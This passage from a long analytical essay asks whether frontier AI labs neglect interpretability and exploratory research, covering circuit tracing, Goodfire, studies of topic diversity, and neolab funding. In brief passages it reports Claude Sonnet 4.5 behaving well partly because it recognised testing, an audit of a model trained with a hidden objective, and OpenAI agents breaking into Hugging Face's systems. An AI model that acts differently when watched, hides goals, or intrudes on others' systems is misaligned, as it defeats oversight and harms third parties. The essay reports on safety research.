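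The experiment also showed that autoencoders could reveal flaws in a dataset. Early on, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones detected question marks, because only the harmless data contained questions. The researchers removed this accidental clue, which helped the linear probe as well. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that such cases explain the mixed results, because autoencoders are weak at acting on a concept that researchers already have in mind but good at finding ones they hadn't thought of. Google DeepMind's main task involved a known concept. The company still went on to release Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of autoencoders for its open models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, added it in January 2026.

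### Anthropic's circuits and its 2027 goal

Anthropic kept working on autoencoders and built a more ambitious method on the same idea, circuit tracing, which it published in March 2025. Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer affect features in later ones. When the researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento. Claude had therefore worked out the intermediate step rather than simply memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

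Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on circuit tracing, said in O’Reilly’s *Generative AI in the Real World* that the work resembles biology. His team looks for parts of a model that become active in a certain context, then turns them off to see whether the behaviour stops. He said models often determine their output several tokens in advance, although they produce one token at a time. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours of human work.

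A month later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He feared that AI would become extremely powerful before anybody could inspect it properly, and he wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the subject. So a year before Stern spoke to CNBC, the head of a frontier lab agreed that interpretability was neglected, in that it received too few resources for its value. But he also said that Anthropic was increasing its own effort rather than deprioritising the subject.

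Anthropic has kept publishing interpretability research. In June, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a new type of sparse autoencoder, more than a year after Google DeepMind had cut back on the method. In July, according to a summary on RSS Parrot, the company said that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. In November, two of its researchers, one of them in its fellowship programme, published work on single neurons. None of this comes close to detecting most of a model's problems reliably, and the 2027 goal looks hard to reach.

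### OpenAI's sparse models

OpenAI has tried to make models that are easier to understand in the first place. Its best-known project of this kind, *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, used transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers could trace a complete circuit in such a model for a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The project appears on Neuronpedia beside tools from Goodfire, Alibaba and several university groups.

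The drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary one of similar ability, so no lab could sell a product built this way. Most interpretability research studies the current kind of model, but this project changes the model itself for a purpose that doesn't improve benchmark scores. The project is good evidence that a lab under heavy competitive pressure can still fund some exploratory work, though it doesn't show how much.

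### Checks before and during release

Labs have begun to use interpretability when they decide whether a model is safe to release. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers worried that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. They found internal representations connected with that recognition and suppressed them, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. Ordinary tests, which record only what a model does, could hardly have shown this. By 2026 such methods had become varied enough to warrant a guide, which follows the published safety assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* is loosely based on that guide.

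An earlier exercise at Anthropic shows the value of access to a model and its training data more clearly than the value of interpretability. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data. The successful teams could use sparse autoencoders, among other tools, but the researchers found that searching the training data by meaning was also effective.

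The interpretability tools that have spread are the simplest ones. Google has used probes to help detect misuse of Gemini. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with two members of Goodfire's staff, discusses how the Japanese company Rakuten uses a related technique to find personal data in text before it goes to the wrong place. These detectors are useful, but they don't explain how a model works.

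### How much the labs spend

Nobody outside the labs knows how much they spend on interpretability or how many people work on it. Astral Codex Ten remarked that tens of millions of dollars went into the field after the breakthrough of 2023, which is the nearest thing to a total. If that means $50 million, it is 1% of the roughly $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone spent on research and development compute in 2024. The comparison is very loose, because interpretability research probably spends more on salaries than on chips.

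An interpretability team may grow and still receive a smaller share of its lab's compute. OpenAI expected its spending on research and development compute to rise by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, so an interpretability team there would have lost share if its compute grew more slowly than that.

Publications are easier to count than money, but they are a poor measure of how much of its budget a lab spends on interpretability. Goodfire listed seven pieces of research between 7 May and 11 June 2026, about one every five days. That is a lot for a start-up, though some were short. A lab could match that rate with a tiny part of its budget.

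### Who pays for safety research

The best argument that interpretability is neglected comes from economics and doesn't depend on these figures. A lab that develops a method for finding dangerous behaviour in AI models pays the whole cost, but the method benefits everyone who might suffer from an accident. Economists would therefore expect a lab to do too little of this research, with or without a race.

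Suppose a method would cost $100 million to develop and would prevent accidents costing society $1 billion. If each of three labs would bear 5% of that damage through lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation, each would gain $50 million from the method, so none would pay for it alone. Together they would gain $150 million, enough to justify sharing the cost, but each would prefer the other two to pay. The public would gain far more than the three labs combined.

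Anthropic's circuit tracing shows how easily the benefits of interpretability research spread. The company published its method, and *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how the start-up Goodfire reproduced it. Other researchers have since released their own circuit-tracing tools on Neuronpedia. This is very good for science, but it means Anthropic kept only a small part of the value of its work.

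The reply is that labs also need interpretability themselves. If the method in the example saved its developer another $60 million by speeding up the search for faults in new models, the lab would gain $110 million and would pay for the research without help. Amodei made a similar point in his essay. He said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need to know the reason for a decision, and that rivals who disliked this should invest in interpretability too. On this view, competition could increase interpretability research. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, describes uses that range from auditing and editing models to studying one trained on DNA.

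The events of 2026 support the reply, at least for OpenAI. That summer, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general counted the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An accident that ends in court can cost a lab a lot of money, so OpenAI then had strong reasons of its own to understand what its models were doing.

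But labs have stronger private reasons to fund some kinds of interpretability than others. A lab will pay for tools that help it fix a model before launch. It has less reason to pay for research that might show the whole approach is unsafe, or for evidence that would let outsiders check its claims. Interpretability could therefore be well funded overall while the part that matters most to the public is neglected.

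### Goodfire

Goodfire is the clearest test of whether outside companies can gain from interpretability. It started in 2024, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. Amodei said at the time that he hoped to turn black-box neural networks into systems people can understand and control more easily. In February 2026, Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

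OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while staff were trying to work out how the company's AI had caused the summer's security breaches. A senior OpenAI manager suggested a price of more than $5 billion, four times Goodfire's February valuation, or some other kind of deal. IT之家 reported that Goodfire's managers turned down the sale because they thought the company would be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Ricursive Intelligence makes the same argument for staying neutral in chip design.

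The offer can support either side of the argument. It suggests that OpenAI had put too little into interpretability, since a lab with enough expertise of its own would hardly consider paying $5 billion for somebody else's. But OpenAI wouldn't have made the offer if it thought the subject was a distraction from the race. The timing suggests that it changed its mind after the breaches.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations whose staff will work inside the lab. Goodfire will analyse models during training, looking for known risks and for unexpected behaviour that other monitoring might miss. ITPro reported that Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Goodfire is therefore mostly providing the kind of interpretability that a lab has its own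 reasons to pay for.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

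### The argument over single neurons

Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that the field had misunderstood polysemanticity and that researchers could study most neurons directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

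He had helped create the view he was attacking. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper about an image-recognition model with a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and it became a standard example of a model mixing unrelated things. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* noted that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The V shape is a good explanation of why one neuron responds to both, but it's still impossible to tell from that neuron whether the model has detected a cat.

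Cammarata thinks the meanings of many neurons grow out of earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If you look only at the end result, the meanings seem unrelated.

Cammarata's most quoted figure comes from a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so each neuron has two. If 90% of poles had a single job and the two sides were independent, 81% of neurons would have a single job on each side, and those two jobs could differ. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

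A similar project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the subject of the 2023 project, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Chance could move that estimate by about 4 percentage points either way, but what counts as one meaning is a larger source of uncertainty.

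Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and took part in its autoencoder experiment, objected to that. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and said Cammarata defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him.

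Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He told Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when active with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs, and current models are much larger.

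Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers firmer measurements from a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one part of the network raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so that part relies mostly on a few strongly active neurons at a time. An AI system that read a short description of a neuron could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

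Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that a model's computations can be described with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. On a grammar test, about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

Anthropic's neuron research, published in November, helps explain why neurons once looked so confusing. Most earlier work examined what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron contributes to the output. For example, one neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of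 the time or less.

It is less clear whether this makes models safer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's autoencoders had the same weakness. Neurons did better at helping an auditor find behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. They also helped show that most techniques tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

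The warmest reactions to Cammarata's essay came from people outside interpretability. According to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, one OpenAI employee thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, thought it was fine. Although specialists can be too attached to their own methods, these researchers had also seen similar excitement about sparse autoencoders in 2023.

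Goodfire could do this work without a frontier lab's resources largely because Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models. But *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques also work on the labs' own models, whose designs are secret. Goodfire's researchers can now test this at OpenAI, on any models OpenAI gives them access to.

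## What published papers show, and what they miss

Leaked memos and resignations are poor evidence about AI research as a whole. Several groups have tried to measure its variety by sorting large numbers of papers into topics. The best-known attempt is *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), first released in 2020.

### A study from before ChatGPT

Klinger and colleagues started with 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, an online archive where researchers share papers before peer review. About 89,000 of the articles were in four categories devoted to AI and machine learning. The researchers identified terms that were unusually common in those categories, then searched the rest of the archive for papers that used those terms heavily. An algorithm grouped words that tended to occur in the same abstracts. It produced 750 topics, and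 the researchers dropped 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. Each paper could belong to several topics in different proportions.

One of their measures of diversity was entropy, which is higher when more topics have a substantial share of the papers. It is calculated by multiplying each topic's share by the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that share, then adding up the results. If four topics have 25% of the papers each, the entropy is 2 bits. If one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, the same as for about 2.6 equally common topics, even though researchers still publish on all four.

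Entropy ignores how different the topics are. A field split equally between recognising photographs and recognising videos scores 1 bit, the same as one split equally between neural networks and formal logic. The second measure, Rao-Stirling diversity, corrects for this by giving more weight to pairs of topics that rarely appear in the same paper. The third, Weitzman diversity, adds up the differences between topics and ignores how many papers each one has, so a few papers on unusual topics can keep it high.

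On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and was flat from 2017. The third followed a smoother path and levelled off at different times in different versions. The researchers repeated the analysis with another definition of AI, another topic algorithm and an equal number of papers from each year, and got broadly the same results, sometimes with a decline at the end. "Narrowing" is therefore a slightly strong word, since the main finding is that AI research stopped getting broader. The graphs use standardised units, so they show when diversity changed but not whether the change was large.

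The timing is a problem for Stern's argument. Diversity stopped rising about five years before ChatGPT, so the current race can't have started the trend, though it could have prolonged it.

Company research was less varied than the rest. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015, and the samples involving companies scored lower on all three measures. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the computing needed for deep learning, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics.

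The gap is less clear when individual organisations are compared. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published. They ran 12 versions of this comparison using the first two measures. Companies were less diverse in all 12, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The organisations with the least diverse research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft.

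Papers involving companies also averaged 26 citations, against 14 for other papers, and 60% of them had a co-author at an educational institution. These figures may mean that companies drew universities towards their own interests, or that companies went where the most productive research already was. The researchers acknowledged that their study couldn't separate these explanations.

### What later studies found

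Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, used a different source, 494,311 papers from established AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. They sorted the papers into 150 topics and measured how unequal the topics were in size. Inequality fell until about 2012, then began to rise. They considered this consistent with the earlier study by Klinger and colleagues, but that study found diversity still increasing after 2012. Deep learning may have brought new subjects to arXiv while it was already crowding out older ones in the journals.

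Neither of those studies covers the period since ChatGPT. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They compared the words and technical terms in random pairs of papers, scoring each pair from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. In computer science, the average score fell at a nearly constant rate, slowing slightly after 2021. They attributed the fall to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and generative AI. Scores in physics and mathematics hardly changed.

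This is good evidence that computer science has become less varied, but weaker evidence that AI has. If AI's share of computer science papers rises from 20% to 40%, the chance that two random papers are both about AI rises from 4% to 16%, so the discipline would look more uniform even if AI research were as varied as before. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows that AI publications did grow, from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 41% of all computer science publications.

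Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined only AI, using 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". In 2025 there were 3,720, or 19% of that year's papers. They concluded that work was concentrating on fewer themes, most of all at ACL, the main language-processing conference. There, they found, older subjects such as identifying the intended sense of a word had stagnated or declined.

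The directions on Stern's list nevertheless grew quickly. The table gives the number of papers under some of the relevant keywords.

| Keyword | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents based on language models | 1 | 12 | 51 | 0.26% |
| World models | 4 | 10 | 40 | 0.20% |
| State-space models | 3 | 11 | 42 | 0.21% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 0.51% |
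| All papers at the five conferences | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 100% |

Each of the four keywords grew about fourfold in 2025, while the total number of papers rose by 38%. Khanbayov and Kurban picked these keywords because they were growing fast, so they aren't typical of small subjects. The counts are also too low, since researchers label the same subject in different ways. Papers on agents, for example, came to more than 150 under four related keywords. But in the year before Stern spoke, the field as a whole was giving more priority to her three research directions, though they were still tiny compared with language models.

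The clearest evidence against narrowing comes from *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to label 13,388 papers that Hugging Face users picked out between May 2023 and April 2026. The monthly entropy of the labels stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, and new topics kept appearing.

Their conclusion that research is broadening is too strong. The papers were only 2 to 3% of those on arXiv, and users may prefer novelty. The system also counted "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" as two topics. When the researchers merged such labels, five topics accounted for 56% of the papers. The monthly sample more than tripled at its peak, and a larger sample usually contains more rare labels, which raises the entropy. Variety could therefore have fallen modestly even though the entropy stayed flat.

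Together, the studies suggest that research has gradually concentrated on deep learning and then on language models, with a good deal of variety within that subject. They can't easily show how much of the work is exploratory. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reported that experts at a Stanford workshop were still asking whether any automatic method could tell papers with new ideas from those that extend old ones. Topic counts have the same difficulty, since they may put OpenAI's first reasoning model, Moonshot's linear attention and a routine test of a chatbot under the same heading, language models.

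### Do AI tools narrow what scientists study?

Another group of studies examines what happens when scientists use AI. These studies often appear in arguments about narrowing, but most of them don't cover AI labs. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, excluding computer science. They used a language model to map the papers, placing similar ones close together. Samples of AI-assisted papers covered 4.63% less ground than samples of other papers, apparently because scientists use AI where data is plentiful.

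AI-assisted papers were only 0.75% of the total, so even if they are more alike, they can't yet have narrowed natural science by much. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) covers 227 million works and likewise finds AI-supported research concentrated in a few topics close to computer science. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a loss of variety linked to AI use in medicine and social science. Bekkerman and colleagues at first saw a similar loss in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of it disappeared when they removed standard phrases, such as those about licensing and contributors.

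*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) is more relevant to the labs, because OpenAI and several neolabs plan to automate their own research. Tang and Yang used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than papers by people in the same area, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents started from. This supports Sutskever's worry that automated researchers will all look in the same places. However, the experiment tested ideas rather than results, and a lab could instruct its agents to search more widely.

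### One lab, several labs and the whole field

"Research has narrowed" can mean that each lab works on fewer things, that the labs have become more alike, or that the whole field covers less. Stern was talking about work inside a lab, while Tworek compared the labs to airliners to describe how alike they are. Most of the statistics above describe the whole field.

These can move in opposite directions. Suppose three labs of equal size make up an entire field, and we measure diversity by entropy, as before.

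| Situation | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Diversity in each lab | Diversity of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All do the same two things | Half language, half video | Half language, half video | Half language, half video | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each specialises | Language only | Robotics only | World models only | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |
| All copy the same mixture | 60% language, 20% robotics, 20% world models | The same | The same | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |

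When the three labs in the first row specialise, each does a narrower range of work, but the field as a whole becomes more varied. An employee at any of them could truthfully complain that management had cut exploratory work. When the labs then move to the third row, each does a broader range of work, but the field becomes less varied because all three now favour language models.

Klinger and colleagues' data contain hints of this second pattern. Diversity within organisations tended to rise slightly between 2018 and 2020, while the diversity of the field stayed flat. They pointed out that both could happen if organisations were taking up the same topics. The rise was too small and uncertain to support a firm conclusion, but it shows why a broader portfolio at OpenAI wouldn't settle the argument about the industry.

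OpenAI's turn towards coding in 2026 narrowed its work and made the company more like Anthropic. If the people who left then founded companies to pursue what OpenAI had dropped, the field may have kept as many approaches but still lost a great deal in resources. A thousand university papers on alternatives to the transformer, at $10,000 of compute each, would cost $10 million, or 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Because these studies count every paper equally, the subject would appear to be flourishing.

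### What the labs no longer publish

Papers are a particularly poor guide to the large companies' work. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. But in 2024 industry accounted for only 11.5% of AI publications, against 68% for universities, so a study of AI papers mostly covers university research.

Industry's share of papers at the leading conferences has also been falling. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) put the industry-funded share at 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author fell at five AI conferences, and suggested that what remains may be essentially academic research. A falling share doesn't have to mean fewer papers. Klinger and colleagues found that when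 the largest companies' share of arXiv papers began to fall in 2019, those companies were publishing as much as before while everybody else was publishing more.

Google DeepMind, though, changed its rules on publishing. Sifted cited an estimate that the lab produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes how the lab placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and how researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."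 DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

Competition is the most likely reason for this change, since the lab reportedly wanted to keep rivals from benefiting. Klinger and colleagues had written that companies published so freely partly because the technology giants then worked in neighbouring markets and competed little with each other. The race has therefore probably reduced how much of the research outsiders can see, whether or not it has changed the research itself.

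A drop in published exploratory work could mean that a lab is exploring less or that it is publishing a smaller share of its work. Suppose a lab runs 100 exploratory projects a year and publishes 60 of them, then later publishes only 36. It may have cut its projects to 60 and still published 60% of them, or it may have increased them to 120 and published 30%. The number of published projects is the same whether exploration fell by 40% or rose by 20%.

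Secrecy also changes the mix of subjects in published papers, and can make companies' research look more or less varied than it is. Klinger and colleagues expected companies to withhold mostly applied findings, which would make their research look more varied. An embargo on strategic generative AI papers should have the same effect, because work on biology or robotics can still appear. But a promising replacement for the transformer would be highly strategic, so the embargo may hide the most valuable exploration. Google did publish *Nested Learning* after the restrictions began, so either the rules leave room for unusual architectures or Google didn't think this one was worth hiding.

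Frontier companies are releasing less research, and some people outside the labs are trying to reverse the trend. *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers* (Bratton, 2026) describes one response, Andy Konwinski's campaign to get academics to publish more open research. If he succeeds, the field's published work may become more varied even if the labs don't change.

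### Job advertisements, staff, patents and compute

Job advertisements show what a lab wants to do next. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. This shows that both companies are becoming more commercial, but not that they are cutting research, because a fast-growing company can hire more researchers and many more salespeople.

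Dividing the research jobs by topic would be more useful, but the numbers are small. OpenAI's 21 chip-development roles were 3% of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in total, of which only about 50 were in research. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or none. OpenAI had seven robotics openings that March but disbanded its robotics team in November. A long series would be more reliable than one month's listings, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* now includes a daily archive of advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

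Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Among the people who left Google DeepMind in the previous year, 19.2% specialised in language models and multimodal systems (which also handle images or sound), compared with 15.6% of those who joined. The lab gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. One would expect the opposite from a lab that was dropping everything except language models.

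The difference probably means that language-model specialists became a smaller share of DeepMind's staff, not that their number fell, as Nolan claims. DeepMind was recently hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, it would lose 19 language-model specialists among 100 departures and gain 31 among 200 arrivals.

A person's specialism is also a poor guide to their current work. The Financial Times found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold researchers within a year, some to projects related to Gemini and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. A count of arrivals and departures does not include these moves. Combining such counts with internal staff lists could show whether scientists hired for other subjects end up working on the main model, but only the labs have those lists.

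Klinger and colleagues recommended patents as another check. A patent can reveal work that a company never described in a paper, but patent offices normally don't publish an application until 18 months after filing. An application that a lab filed on the day of the CNBC article would appear in October 2027. A lab may also prefer to keep a training method secret instead of patenting it, since it would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method.

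Compute would be the best measure, but Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. Outsiders can estimate the compute behind a finished model from its hardware, but not the compute spent on failed experiments. Without revealing its methods, a lab could publish the percentages of its research compute that go to interpretability and to alternatives to language models. Two years of these figures would show whether the lab had deprioritised either.

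## Whether smaller organisations can take up the work

Neolabs don't publish their research budgets either, but most announce how much money they raise. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs that started within two years and raised $23 billion between them. The investment firm Radical Ventures counts more than 40, with over $40 billion raised. Another investment firm, Leonis Capital, counts 119, with $94.3 billion raised, according to the Chinese version of its report in Sina Tech's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

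### Why the counts differ

The three sources cover similar but not identical periods. Kotite and Rosenberg write in *Radical Reads* that their firm's total covers money raised since 2024. Leonis's total also covers money raised since then, but The Economist counted companies by when they started. The French company Mistral started in 2023, so it can appear in Leonis's list, but a 2026 count of companies started in the previous two years would leave it out.

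The definition of a neolab matters more. Radical defines neolabs as start-ups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, usually with founders from leading AI companies or universities. Leonis also includes makers of humanoid robots, military drones and new drugs, and many Chinese companies. The average neolab raised about $0.8 billion by The Economist's and Leonis's figures, and about $1 billion by Radical's. The totals therefore differ mainly because Leonis counts four times as many companies as The Economist.

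Alternatives to the frontier labs' methods have far less money behind them than the labs themselves. Radical attributes $15 billion in funding to neolabs pursuing general intelligence, a category that includes work on world models and other new approaches. The frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion, more than 25 times as much.

Radical and Leonis are both venture capital firms with an interest in the subject. Radical owns shares in Periodic Labs, Ricursive Intelligence and World Labs, among others, and ends its report by inviting founders of neolabs to get in touch. Leonis, though, is fairly sceptical in its report about what investors are buying.

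### What investors are paying for

Funding on this scale shows that investors believe the large labs have left an opening, but it doesn't show that they are right. Investors can also sensibly back a company that will probably fail. Suppose a neolab has a 5% chance of succeeding in its research and returning 30 times their money, a 40% chance of selling its team to a larger company for what they invested, and otherwise returns nothing. Their expected return is 1.9 times their money. Radical accepts that most neolabs won't reach the frontier, and says that one success may justify a whole portfolio.

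Part of the cost is hiring researchers. Leonis thinks that only a few thousand people can credibly lead the training of a model close to the frontier. To hire one, a neolab has to compete with offers of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which it can do only if its own shares look valuable. Leonis therefore treats a high valuation as a recruiting tool. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* similarly describes a first round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to secure a team of five to ten leading researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can make them an offer. That is $10 million to $40 million per researcher.

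This helps explain why valuations can change so much with so little new evidence. In late 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tried to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, about four times its previous $12 billion, but failed to complete the round. Leonis found that only 16 of its 119 companies had disclosed any revenue. Mistral, with about $400 million in annual revenue, and the robotics company Skild, with $30 million, were both valued at $14 billion.

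Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 neolabs, more than any venture capital firm. It also sells chips to neolabs and their larger rivals, so it can profit from a neolab even if its research fails.

Leonis still gives Stern some support. It says researchers start companies when their confidence in an idea exceeds the compute their lab will give them, as seems to have happened to Jerry Tworek. But some researchers would feel short of compute even at a lab that divided it perfectly, because people overestimate their own ideas to different degrees. The most confident are also the most likely to resign. Investors face a similar problem, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who has most overestimated the value of the prize.

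Radical Ventures argues more directly on its blog that large technology companies have little incentive to abandon the transformer after investing billions in it, while neolabs can start afresh. A new design may not be able to use the software, trained models and experience that the money bought. That is a better reason to keep the transformer than the spending itself, which cannot be recovered.

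### What the neolabs have produced

Fewer than 35% of the neolabs in The Economist's count (at most ten companies) had a commercial product or service. Slightly more than half (about 15) had published code, often for research demonstrations. Having no product is not a serious failing for companies that put research first, most of which are very young. The lack of published code matters more because it makes their research harder to judge, although a company with a valuable discovery might keep it secret.

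The table compares four of the best-funded companies.

| Company | Research bet | Money raised | Compute | Staff | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A new direction that it keeps secret | About $8 billion | Due to grow tenfold | About 50 | No public model |
| Thinking Machines | General models that customers can adapt | Over $2 billion | At least 1 gigawatt, starting in early 2027 | Four co-founders have left | A training tool and one large model |
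| Flapping Airplanes | Training with less data and compute | About $1.2 billion | Unknown | 11 in January 2026 | Nothing on sale |
| Discovery Loop | Automating experiments | $1.2 billion | Google as cloud partner | 43 | Early results, shown privately |

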